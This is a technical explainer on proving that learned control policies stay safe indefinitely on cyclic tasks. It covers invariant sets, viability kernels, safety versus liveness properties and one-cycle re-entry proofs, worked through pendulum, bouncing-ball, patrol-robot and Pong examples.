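# Safety verification of learned control policies for tasks that cycle forever

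## Learned control policies, the inverted pendulum and safety without a time limit

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observed state of a physical system to a control action. It is trained on data rather than derived by an engineer. Safety verification means proving that the policy keeps the system within acceptable limits, rather than just observing it for a while. For some tasks, such as landing a drone or setting down a load with a robot arm, the proof can stop when the task ends. Other tasks, such as keeping a robot walking, a ball bouncing or a spacecraft circling its target, have no planned end, so the policy has to be safe at every step, however long the system runs.

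### The closed loop and the pendulum

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the dynamics of a controlled system as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).

Here x_k is the state at time step k, u_k is the action, w_k is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and the function f gives the next state. A policy π supplies the action, u_k = π(x_k). Substituting the policy into the equation gives the closed loop, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k), in which the current state and the disturbances determine everything that follows. Many training methods let the policy act partly at random. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) points out that the finished policy takes only its most likely action, so an analyst can treat it as deterministic.

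The usual small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that stands on a pivot and falls over unless a motor at the pivot corrects it. Long and colleagues use the equation

θ̈ = (g/ℓ) sin θ − (β/(mℓ²)) θ̇ + u/(mℓ²).

The angle θ is zero when the rod points straight up, θ̇ is the angular velocity and θ̈ is the angular acceleration. The constant g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ℓ is the length of the rod, m is the mass, β is a friction coefficient and u is the motor's torque. The state is the pair (θ, θ̇). The gravity term has the same sign as θ, so gravity pushes a leaning rod further from upright.

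In a popular variant, the cart-pole, a pole swings freely on a hinge on top of a cart, and the policy can only push the cart left or right along a track. The system's state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

### What a finite episode can show

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a simulator or a real machine returns the next state and a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward. In that total, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

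Training normally runs in episodes with a time limit. In *Cart Pole*, an environment in the public test library Gymnasium, the policy earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version). Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, which also has a cart, allows a tilt of 0.2 radians and up to 1,000 steps by default.

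A perfect score on either means that the policy did not fail within the time limit from the starting states tested. Suppose a policy holds the pole upright but lets the cart drift outward from the centre by 0.0045 units per step. It earns all 500 points, but the cart crosses the position limit at step 534. The policy earns the same reward at every step, so the score does not reveal the drift.

Discounting makes it harder to train such faults away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps ahead counts for less than 0.7 percent of its undiscounted value. Moving γ closer to 1 gives later penalties more weight, but Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found that all the standard algorithms they tried did poorly on endless tasks when γ was large.

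A time limit can also teach the wrong behaviour. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper on 300-step episodes and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to dive forward just before the end, because the dive added distance and the episode ended before it fell. This is the right behaviour for a 300-step task but useless for hopping indefinitely.

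"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" proposes a one-line change to the training rule for endless tasks. When an episode stops only because time ran out, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state instead of counting the future as zero. A simulated hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. Short training episodes therefore do not rule out a durable policy, but the evidence of durability was again a finite run.

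Training directly on the endless task does not guarantee safety either. Wan and colleagues removed the time limits from several simulated robot tasks and applied a penalty of 10 for every fall, after which the robot started again. Across these tests, policies trained without time limits earned more reward on the endless task than policies trained on episodes, but they did so by resetting more often. A policy can therefore earn a high long-run reward while still failing regularly.

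The clearest case comes from a physical cart-pole built from industrial parts, on which Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained policies to swing the pole up and then balance it indefinitely. The policy saved after 105 training episodes looked fine in its 400-step (20-second) test. But in several of five longer runs, of up to 4,800 steps (four minutes), it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. A policy saved 29 episodes later held the pole in all five runs. They wrote that they preferred this later policy "with increased confidence, but not absolute certainty", which is about as much as five runs can support.

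### Sets that a run never leaves

Even a longer test covers only a finite time. Proving that a policy stays safe forever requires a property that, if it holds at one step, also holds at the next. Control theory expresses such properties as sets of states.

The constraint set contains all states that are currently acceptable, such as those with a pole angle below 12 degrees. Safety on an endless task means never leaving this set. Schoellig and colleagues stress that some states satisfy every constraint even though no sequence of actions can prevent a later violation, so checking the present state is not enough.

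An invariant set is a set that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If a run starts in an invariant set that lies within the constraint set, the run is safe for all time. This follows by induction, because whenever the state is in the invariant set at one step, it is also in the set at the next.

The check is just as local in continuous time, where proving that a system stays in a set forever requires checking only its direction of motion at the set's boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this result to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If the set consists of all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing along the system's motion at any boundary point.

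Whether a set is invariant depends on both the system and its policy. If no policy has been chosen, the corresponding notion is a controlled invariant set, where from every state some admissible control keeps the system in the set forever. The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes it as the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for all time, and a run that leaves it fails within finite time.

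No policy can stay safe forever from a state outside the kernel. If one could, the states that its runs visit from there would form a set that it never leaves, and adding them to the kernel would give a larger controlled invariant set. But the kernel is already the largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives this argument for systems with random transitions and shows that no stationary policy (one that does not change with time) is safe with probability 1 from a state outside the kernel.

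The literature does not always follow these definitions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for the constraint set, while Ames and colleagues use it for a set that the controller is meant to make invariant. The amount of proof behind a claim that a policy "stays in the safe set" can therefore vary greatly.

The standard grid method for computing the kernel, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backward from the violating states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Kim and colleagues could use it for a point mass moving in a plane, which has four state variables. For larger systems, engineers usually settle for a smaller set that some known controller keeps invariant. As *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) explains, this is sound because every such set inside the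 constraints is part of the kernel, even when the definitions require safety against all permitted disturbances. However, the smaller set leaves out some states from which a controller could have kept the system safe, and these are treated as unsafe.

### An acceptable state that is already lost

For the pendulum the kernel can be worked out by hand. Take m = 0.15 kg and ℓ = 0.5 m, the values of Long and colleagues, but give the motor a weak limit of u_max = 0.3 N·m. Let the constraint set be |θ| ≤ 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Ignore friction, and replace sin θ by θ, which is accurate for small angles:

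θ̈ = ω₀²θ + u/(mℓ²), with ω₀ = √(g/ℓ) ≈ 4.43 per second.

Now write z = −u/(mgℓ). This is the angle at which the present torque would exactly balance gravity, and the equation becomes θ̈ = ω₀²(θ − z). Caron (2026), in *Koopman DCM*, starts from the same equation for legged robots, with the robot's horizontal centre of mass in place of θ and a point on the ground under its feet in place of z. He then isolates the unstable part of the motion, ξ = θ + θ̇/ω₀. Differentiating gives

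ξ̇ = θ̇ + θ̈/ω₀ = θ̇ + ω₀(θ − z) = ω₀(ξ − z).

So ξ moves away from z, and it moves faster the further away it is. The definition of ξ also gives θ̇ = ω₀(ξ − θ), which means that the pendulum's angle always moves toward ξ and follows it with a short delay.

The torque limit restricts z to |z| ≤ u_max/(mgℓ). With these parameters, mgℓ is 0.736 N·m and the bound is 0.408 radians.

- If ξ is above 0.408, then ξ̇ ≥ ω₀(ξ − 0.408) > 0 for every torque the motor can produce. The excess at least doubles every 0.16 seconds, and the pendulum falls. The same holds with signs reversed below −0.408.
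- If |ξ| is below 0.408, the torque u = −mgℓξ is within the limit and holds ξ still. A slightly larger torque in the same direction shrinks ξ toward zero, and the angle follows.

The state is therefore recoverable exactly when

|θ + θ̇/ω₀| < u_max/(mgℓ).

For a pendulum at rest, this gives about 0.41 radians, or 23 degrees (0.42 radians with the exact sine). On the boundary, the motor can hold ξ but never reduce it, so the viability kernel consists of all states with |θ| ≤ 0.5 and |ξ| ≤ 0.408. *Balance control using both ZMP and COM height variations* (2017) states a related condition, that the state of a walking robot whose height varies is viable only if the divergent part of its motion stays bounded.

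A pendulum at rest at 0.35 radians (20 degrees) has ξ = 0.35, which is below 0.408. The policy u = −1.1 mgℓξ brings the rod upright with a torque of 0.283 N·m at the start and less from then on. A pendulum at only 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) but moving outward at 1.5 radians per second has ξ = 0.2 + 1.5/4.43 = 0.54. Its angle is within even the 12-degree limit of the cart-pole benchmark, yet the rod crosses 0.5 radians after 0.24 seconds with the motor pulling back at full torque. Friction does not prevent this. With β = 0.1, the value Long and colleagues use, the same derivation divides the velocity by 5.96 instead of 4.43, which gives ξ = 0.45, still above 0.408.

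An episode that ended within that quarter of a second would earn a perfect score. The same gap between the rod becoming unrecoverable and the failure being recorded appears wherever an experimenter defines failure by the angle alone. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), which searches for disturbances that make a neural pendulum policy fail, defines failure as reaching 0.5 radians, the angle at which gravity overcomes that pendulum's 2 N·m motor. A rod moving outward becomes unrecoverable at a smaller angle.

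The kernel depends on the motor and on the constraint set. If the limit is tightened to 12 degrees, a pendulum passing through upright at 1.7 radians per second is no longer viable, because full torque stops its fall only at 15.5 degrees. An invariant set also depends on the policy. A policy that never uses more than 0.2 N·m cannot recover from any state with |ξ| above 0.27, though the motor has enough torque to recover from some of them.

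Some work on safe learning requires safety only over a finite horizon rather than forever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with high probability. This can accept states that are bound to fail after the horizon ends. For example, a pendulum at rest at 0.408 radians is 0.00025 radians past the largest angle from which it can recover, and even under full torque it crosses 0.5 radians in about 1.5 seconds. A one-second horizon would miss this failure, but a two-second horizon would be long enough to detect it. The creeping cart needs a far longer horizon, and nobody knows in advance how long the slowest fault will take to appear.

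### Where the proof may stop

In a reach-avoid task, the system has to reach a goal set without entering unsafe states on the way. The task ends when it reaches the goal, and the proof may end there too. For example, suppose the goal is an angle within 0.05 radians of upright, and the pendulum swings through it at 2 radians per second. A verifier can prove the reach-avoid claim, but at the top ξ = 2/4.43 = 0.45, so the rod falls over on the far side. If the task is to balance the rod, the proof also has to cover what happens after the rod reaches the goal.

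A finite-time check can guarantee safety indefinitely if the system ends in a suitable set. Kim and colleagues define a recoverable set as the states from which a given policy respects the constraints until time T and is inside a chosen terminal set at time T. When that terminal set is controlled invariant, the check establishes safety up to time T, and a controller that holds the system in the set keeps it safe afterwards.

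A small neighbourhood of upright works as the terminal set for balancing, but staying inside a set is not enough for walking or circling, since a robot that stands still does that too. Ames and colleagues recall Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety, which requires that bad things never happen, and liveness, which requires that good things eventually do. A cyclic task needs both, because the system has to stay within its limits and also keep returning to certain states (recurrence) or settle into a repeating motion (a limit cycle). An invariant set alone proves neither recurrence nor a limit cycle.

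## Four things that cycling forever can mean

A task with no end can require the closed loop to remain in a set, to settle into one periodic motion, to return to a set within a time limit, or to return to it infinitely often. Proving one of these requirements often does not prove another. Three tasks show the differences: a pendulum that must rotate forever, a ball that a player must keep bouncing, and a robot that patrols two rooms.

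### The definitions

Let x(t) be the state of the closed loop at time t, and let C be a set of states.

- C is invariant, as before, if no run that starts in C ever leaves it.
- A run converges to a periodic motion x*, where x*(t + P) = x*(t) for some period P, if its distance from the closed curve that x* traces shrinks to zero.
- C is T-recurrent if, for every run that starts in C and every time t ≥ 0, there is a time t′ with t < t′ ≤ t + T at which the run is in C.
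- A run meets the Büchi condition for C if for every time t there is some later time t′ at which it is in C. There is no limit on t′ − t.

The definition of T-recurrence follows *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The Büchi condition is named after Büchi automata, which accept a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Control theorists usually call a set "recurrent" if every run that starts in it returns to it infinitely often.

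The definition of convergence uses the distance to the whole curve, min_τ ‖x(t) − x*(τ)‖ in the notation of MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*, a course text on robot control. The distance to a point moving along the curve would not work, because a difference in timing can last forever. If two identical pendulums rotate in the same way but one started a tenth of a second later, they stay a tenth of a second apart, although both follow the same curve. A constant x* also satisfies x*(t + P) = x*(t), so the definition has to exclude equilibria if the task requires continued motion.

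Linear temporal logic gives a compact way to write such requirements. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and adds two operators to ordinary logic. G ("globally", also written □) means "now and at every later step", and F ("finally", also written ◇) means "now or at some later step". Staying in the constraint set is then

G safe,

or "always safe". The Büchi condition is

G F goal,

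or "always eventually goal". At every step of the run, a visit to the goal is either happening or still to come, so the visits never run out.

The order of the operators matters. F G goal, "eventually always goal", means that from some point on, the run stays in the goal. Convergence to the curve has this form, since for every ε > 0 the run eventually comes within ε of the curve and stays there.

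### Which requirement implies which

An invariant set is T-recurrent for every T > 0, since a run that starts in the set never leaves it. Every run that starts in a T-recurrent set meets the Büchi condition.

Neither implication holds in reverse. A T-recurrent set need not be invariant, because runs may leave it for up to T. For the other implication, suppose the patrol robot waits one minute in a room before it leaves for the other, and doubles the wait each time, so that after twenty doublings it waits about two years. It visits both rooms infinitely often, but no T bounds the gaps between visits.

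The doubling robot needs a counter that can grow without limit. If the closed loop has only N states, including the policy's memory, and every possible run meets the Büchi condition, then no gap between visits exceeds N steps. A longer gap would repeat some state without a visit in between, and a run could repeat that cycle forever. This argument fails for systems that are only guaranteed to return with probability 1, because some runs can stay away for any length of time.

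If the dynamics are continuous, convergence to a periodic motion implies recurrence to any open set that the motion passes through. Once the run is close enough to the motion, it visits the set at least once per period. But getting close may take a long time, and the run may break a constraint on the way. The periodic motion may also pass through unsafe states, so convergence does not imply staying in the constraint set. None of the other three requirements implies convergence. For example, a robot that waits in each room for a random time of up to five minutes patrols reliably but never settles into a periodic motion.

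A run that stands still inside C satisfies invariance, T-recurrence and the Büchi condition for C, so requiring the system to return to one set does not force it to move. To force movement, the specification must require repeated visits to each of at least two sets that do not overlap.

Recurrence also says little about where the system goes between visits. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, point out that the unlimited kind does not bound how far a run travels before it returns. For a closed and bounded set that is recurrent within τ seconds, they prove that a run never gets further from the set than

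F(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L,

where F is the highest speed of the state on the set and L measures how fast neighbouring runs can separate (for L = 0 the bound is Fτ). If F and L are both 1, a limit of one second keeps the run within 1.7 units of the set and a limit of two seconds within 6.4. This is a real bound, but nothing prevents an unsafe state from lying inside it.

In some systems the excursions eventually stop. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) proves that every run from a closed, bounded, recurrent set eventually stays in it for good, provided that no long-run motion of the system touches the set's boundary. This suits the paper's aim of finding the states that settle at an equilibrium. A cyclic task usually violates the condition. For example, a rotating pendulum crosses the boundary of any small region around upright on every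 turn.

### What a finite run can violate

So far, "safety" has meant never leaving the constraint set. Computer scientists use "safety property" for a wider class of properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of infinite runs and contrast safety properties with liveness properties.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
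- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. In symbols, for every finite α there is an infinite β such that the run αβ is in P.

G safe is a safety property, because the first unsafe state violates it and nothing later can undo the violation. G F goal is a liveness property, because a run that has gone a million steps without visiting the goal can still satisfy it if visits begin at the next step and never stop.

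A finite test can therefore refute G safe but never prove it. On its own, it can never refute a liveness property. A patrol robot that has stayed parked in room A for a month could still visit room B infinitely often afterwards. Convergence to a periodic motion is also a liveness property, since a run that has wandered for any finite time could still converge later. A finite test can prove some liveness properties, such as "the goal is eventually reached", which a single arrival proves. It cannot prove G F goal, because the visits could stop after the test ends.

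The definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including sequences that the physical system cannot produce. An engineer who has a model of the system can therefore sometimes conclude more from a finite run. For example, a pendulum that hangs at rest with its motor permanently off will never reach the top again. The finite run refutes "top infinitely often" only when combined with the equations of motion.

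A time limit changes the classification. Write F≤T for "within T time units", so that

G F≤T goal

means that a visit always follows within T. As soon as T has passed without a visit, the run has violated the requirement, and no later visit repairs it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response "within a certain amount of time" has many characteristics of safety, while a response at some unspecified time is a classical liveness property. He defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. The condition matters because a mathematical run can contain infinitely many events before the clock reaches the deadline. Such a run never visits the goal, but at no finite point has it missed the deadline.

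Adding a timer c to the state makes the same change explicit. The timer counts up and returns to zero at each visit to the goal. If it starts at zero, a run satisfies G F≤T goal exactly when it satisfies G (c ≤ T), which only requires staying in a set, with one extra state variable. Van Wijk and colleagues note that signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous signals, can express repeated return with such time-bounded operators. Their work addresses the harder problem of enforcing the return while changing the policy's actions as little as possible.

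Whether a property is a safety or a liveness property also determines the kind of proof. For safety properties, Alpern and Schneider cite invariance arguments, in which each step preserves some condition. A liveness proof needs a quantity that decreases and cannot decrease forever, such as an upper limit on the number of steps until the next visit. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a reach-avoid task combines "no unsafe state before the goal" with "the goal is eventually reached".

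### A pendulum that must rotate forever

Take the pendulum with no friction and no motor torque. With θ = 0 at the top, its equation is θ̈ = (g/ℓ) sin θ. Define

E = ½θ̇² + (g/ℓ) cos θ,

which is the mechanical energy divided by mℓ². Differentiating gives

dE/dt = θ̇(θ̈ − (g/ℓ) sin θ) = 0,

so E is constant along every run. A pendulum at rest at the top has E = g/ℓ, which is 19.62 for ℓ = 0.5 m.

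Now choose two numbers a and b with g/ℓ < a < b, and consider the band of states with a ≤ E ≤ b. The band is invariant because E never changes. It also contains no equilibrium. The pendulum can rest only at the top, where E = g/ℓ, or at the bottom, where E = −g/ℓ, and both values lie below the band. In fact, the speed never comes near zero, because

θ̇² = 2(E − (g/ℓ) cos θ) ≥ 2(a − g/ℓ) > 0.

A velocity that never reaches zero cannot change sign, so every run in the band rotates in one direction forever.

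The energy equation also links the speeds at the top and the bottom:

θ̇²_bottom = θ̇²_top + 4g/ℓ.

A pendulum that passes the top at 2 radians per second passes the bottom at √(4 + 78.48) ≈ 9.1 radians per second. Since its speed is never below 2, a full turn takes at most 2π/2 ≈ 3.1 seconds. Integrating the exact speed over the circle gives 1.29 seconds. Faster runs take less time, so if a corresponds to a speed of 2 at the top, every run in the band returns to the top within 1.29 seconds. Here the invariant set does establish recurrence, because it excludes speeds below 2 radians per second.

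The time limit depends on the lower edge a. If we instead allow all states with E > g/ℓ, every run still rotates forever and crosses the top infinitely often. But the pendulum spends longer near the top when it crosses more slowly, and each tenfold reduction in its speed there adds about one second to the turn. No single T therefore covers every run, even though each run has its own period.

Other choices of set do not capture the task at all. If the only constraint is a speed limit of 12 radians per second, a pendulum hanging at rest obeys it forever. The same pendulum satisfies "bottom infinitely often", and one balanced upright satisfies "top infinitely often". Requiring both forces the pendulum to move, but it could still go over the top, reverse, and come back the other way. Staying in the part of the band with θ̇ > 0 excludes such reversals as well.

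The frictionless pendulum, however, does not converge to a limit cycle. Every run in the band is periodic, but a run with a top speed of 2.0 and a run with a top speed of 2.1 never approach each other, so no periodic motion is isolated. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a closed region that runs never leave and that contains no equilibrium must contain a closed orbit, but the orbit need not be a stable limit cycle. This theorem holds only for systems with two state variables, so it does not apply to the cart-pole, which has four.

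With friction, the band is no longer invariant, because the pendulum loses energy until it drops out of the band. A strong enough motor can replace the lost energy. With the friction coefficient of 0.1 used earlier, cancelling friction at the bottom takes 0.91 N·m, three times the limit of the weak motor in the balancing example. A policy that adds energy when the pendulum is too slow and removes it when it is too fast can make nearby motions converge to one of the rotations, which is then a stable limit cycle.

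### A ball that must keep bouncing

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for computing shields, uses a bouncing ball as its running example. The state is the ball's height p and velocity v. Every 0.1 seconds a player chooses whether to try to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres above the ground. A successful hit pushes the ball downward, so it strikes the ground faster and rebounds higher. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce. If it is very slow when it lands, it enters a state called Stop and the game is over.

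Brorholt and colleagues write "keep the ball bouncing", which sounds like a liveness property, as the safety property G ¬Stop, where ¬ means "not". An earlier paper, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), expresses the same task as never reaching a state with p ≤ 0.01 and |v| ≤ 1. The safety property is enough here because gravity always brings the ball back down, so a ball that never stops must keep bouncing. Forbidding a robot to fall does not ensure that it keeps moving, because no similar force acts on it.

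Counting bounces would be a worse specification. Suppose a ball leaves the ground at 5 m/s and keeps exactly 90 percent of its speed at each bounce. Its flights last 1.02 seconds, then 0.92, then 0.83, and so on. In this idealised model, the ball bounces infinitely often but comes to rest after 10.2 seconds. Henzinger's condition on the progress of time excludes such runs. The Stop state also excludes them, by ending the run once the ball is too slow.

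The ball also has acceptable states that are already lost. In free flight the energy per unit mass, gp + ½v², stays constant, so reaching four metres takes a launch speed of at least √(2 · 9.81 · 4) ≈ 8.86 m/s. A ball that leaves the ground at 8 m/s rises only to 3.3 metres. The player can never hit it again, and it slows at every bounce until it stops. With the same 10 percent loss per bounce, it would keep bouncing for 14 seconds before its launch speed fell below 1 m/s, so a ten-second test would record no failure. Even a ball that just clears four metres may be lost. If its peak is less than about 1.2 centimetres above that height, it spends under 0.1 seconds in reach and can enter and leave that range between two of the player's choices.

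A ball that never stops bounces infinitely many times, but the time between bounces may have no limit, because repeated hits could send the ball higher and higher. In one version of the 2025 shield, any departure from the ranges 0 ≤ p ≤ 11 and −13 ≤ v ≤ 13 counts as unsafe, which rules out hitting a ball that is already too fast. This stronger safety requirement also limits the time between bounces, since a ball that leaves the ground at no more than 13 m/s lands again within 2 · 13/9.81 ≈ 2.7 seconds. In either version, the ball cannot converge to a periodic motion, because the random losses make successive bounces differ.

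### A patrol between two rooms

For mobile robots, the Büchi condition is a standard way to specify surveillance. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 reusable patterns from them. Their "visit" pattern asks the robot to reach each location at least once, while "patrolling" asks it to keep returning. For rooms A and B, patrolling is

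G F A ∧ G F B,

where ∧ means "and". In an example with three locations, a robot that visits all of them once and then alternates forever between the first and the third violates the patrolling pattern, because it has abandoned the second.

A robot parked in room A satisfies G safe if A is safe. It also satisfies G F A and meets any time limit for returning to A, because it never leaves. It fails only G F B. A shield or filter that enforces only G safe would let it stay there.

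The patrolling formula allows the robot to visit A a hundred times for each visit to B, and it allows the gaps between visits to grow. Menghi and colleagues define a separate pattern, "fair patrolling", which keeps the numbers of visits to the locations within one of each other. Limiting the gaps requires F≤T in place of F.

With two goal sets, the robot may also need memory. A deterministic policy that sees only the robot's position in the corridor always turns the same way at the midpoint, so it cannot go to B on one pass and to A on the next. The usual remedy is to add a variable that records which room comes next. Könighofer's lecture slides *Model Checking for LTL* use the same device to merge several Büchi conditions into one. A counter makes a copy of the state space for each target, and the run moves to the next copy when it visits the current target. Completing the round infinitely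 often is then a single Büchi condition, but the state space is twice as large for two rooms.

Neither the Büchi condition nor T-recurrence restricts the route. If the corridor passes an open stairwell, a robot that drives over its edge on every trip and somehow continues satisfies G F A ∧ G F B, even with a time limit on each visit. The specification has to add the safety part separately:

G ¬stairwell ∧ G F A ∧ G F B.

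Requiring too much invariance causes the opposite problem. Van Wijk and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only where sin x ≥ 0. Gaps of length π separate these regions. If the drone starts at x = 0 and must always stay where it can determine its position, it can never leave the first region or reach its target at 9π/2. If it only has to return to such a region within π time units, it can reach the target, because crossing each gap at full speed takes exactly π time units.

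Splitting a specification into a safety part and a liveness part helps when the policy is already fixed, because a verifier can prove each part separately. Someone designing a policy has to consider the parts together, because each may be achievable alone even if no policy achieves both. For example, if the stairwell is on the only route between the rooms, a policy can avoid the stairwell forever by staying in A, or keep visiting both rooms by going through it, but it can't do both.

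## Proving endless safety from one verified cycle

A verifier cannot simulate an infinite run, but it can sometimes check one cycle from every possible starting state. If each of those cycles is safe and ends in one of those starting states, the system is safe forever.

### The re-entry argument

Let S be a set of states and N a number of steps. Suppose a verifier proves two facts about every run of the closed loop that starts in S:

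- The run is back in S after k steps, for some k between 1 and N.
- Every state up to step k satisfies the constraints.

Both facts apply again each time the run returns to S. By induction, every step of the run belongs to a stretch that the verifier has covered, so the run is safe for all time. The same proof gives recurrence with a time limit, because the run never stays away from S for more than N steps.

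The states that these runs visit up to their first return form an invariant set inside the constraints. The method's practical advantage is that the verifier does not need a formula for that set. With N = 1, the argument becomes the ordinary invariance check and works only if S itself is invariant, which simple shapes such as boxes usually aren't.

Take the pendulum with the weak motor, without friction and for small angles. The policy u = −1.336θ − 0.3θ̇ turns its equation of motion into θ̈ = −16θ − 8θ̇. Let S be the box |θ| ≤ 0.1, |θ̇| ≤ 0.4. A rod at 0.1 radians that moves outward at 0.4 radians per second leaves the box at once, so the box is not invariant. From there the angle is

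θ(t) = (0.1 + 0.8t)e^(−4t),

which peaks at 0.121 radians and falls back to 0.1 after 0.31 seconds, at a velocity of −0.17. No other run that leaves the box goes further or stays out longer, and the torque never exceeds 0.254 N·m. Every run from the box therefore keeps the angle below 0.122 radians forever, although the proof examines less than a third of a second of motion.

The induction fails if the second cycle can differ from the first in a way that the proof does not cover. If the policy uses a clock or a counter, the state has to include it. If disturbances act on the system, both facts must hold for every permitted disturbance.

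### A toy game of Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an early proof of this kind for a learned policy. Its algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER runs the tree, labels each visited state with the action the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to the labels, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. The finished tree is a short list of threshold tests, which existing solvers can analyse much more easily than a neural network.

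The game is a simplified Pong on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. A ball bounces off the top, the sides and a paddle of length 8 at the bottom. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The policy moves the paddle left or right or leaves it in place.

The starting set Y₀ contains all states with the ball in the upper half of the screen. It places no condition on the paddle, so a new cycle can begin wherever the last one left the paddle. Bounces do not change the ball's vertical speed, which is between 1 and 2 units per step. A trip down the whole screen and back covers 2 · 20 units, so the time limit is

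t_max = ⌈2y_max/v_min⌉ = ⌈2 · 20/1⌉ = 40 steps.

Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that every ball that starts in Y₀ is in Y₀ again within 40 steps. Write s_t for the state at step t. Let φ_t be the statement that s_t follows from s_{t−1} under the game's rules and the tree's action, and let ψ_t be the statement that s_t is in Y₀. The claim is then

(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ψ₀) ⇒ (ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψ₄₀),

where ∨ means "or". The game's rules are linear in each region of the state space, and so are the tree's tests, so the formula consists only of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A solver called Z3 searches for numbers that make the formula false. If it proves that there are none, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starting states. In practice the check was slightly simpler. It started with falling balls and asked only whether each was rising again within 40 steps, since nothing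 can stop a rising ball from reaching the upper half.

The neural network had averaged the maximum score of 250, one point per step, over 50 games. VIPER's 31-node tree also earned a perfect score. Z3 still found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The 250-step games had not revealed this fault, but Z3's 40-step search did because it covered every starting state.

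Bastani and colleagues then tried two repairs by hand. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units without changing the tree. With either repair, Z3 proved that the policy never loses. Each verification task took just under five seconds.

The formula doesn't separately require the ball to stay in play, because a lost ball ends the game and can never return to the upper half. In most systems, a failure doesn't prevent a later return, so the proof must also require every state before the return to be safe, as with the patrol robot and the stairwell.

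The proof also relies on the ball never losing speed. If each bounce slowed the ball, its speed would eventually fall below the lower limit of 1, and the 40-step bound would no longer hold. Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the real Atari game, so they could not attempt a correctness proof. They measured only how far the state can change before the tree chooses a different action.

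### Ten steps of cart-pole

The same paper has a much weaker safety result for a cart-pole whose policy moves the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. Bastani and colleagues stated the requirement that the pole's deviation stay within a limit at every step forever, but they checked only the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. Z3 proved the ten-step version in 1.5 seconds for starting values between −0.05 and 0.05 in all four state variables.

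In the standard benchmark, each step usually lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps last 0.2 seconds. Even a policy that always pushes the cart in the same direction takes about that long to tip the pole past 12 degrees, so the ten-step result rules out only very bad policies. The paper also proves stability near upright, but that is a different property, and the proof is for a different tree.

Re-entry would not have worked here with a set that limits the cart's position, because a cart that keeps moving right never returns to that set. The set would have to be defined by the other three variables. In their conclusion, Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for an invariant set, as they had done for Pong.

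### Reachable sets that stop growing

Z3's analysis of Pong was exact. Exact analysis soon becomes too slow for neural networks and nonlinear dynamics, so verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes two ways to use such sets. A verifier can compute forward from the starting states and check that the result contains no unsafe state, or backward from the unsafe states and check that the result does not contain the current state.

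The verifier also has to follow the surplus states, so the overestimate can compound over long runs. An overestimate of 5 percent per step, with nothing to shrink it, becomes a factor of 131 after 100 steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that tools for checking a single decision are the most mature, while the over-approximations of multi-step methods become more conservative as the horizon grows. Extending a finite check to more steps is therefore not a practical way to guarantee safety forever.

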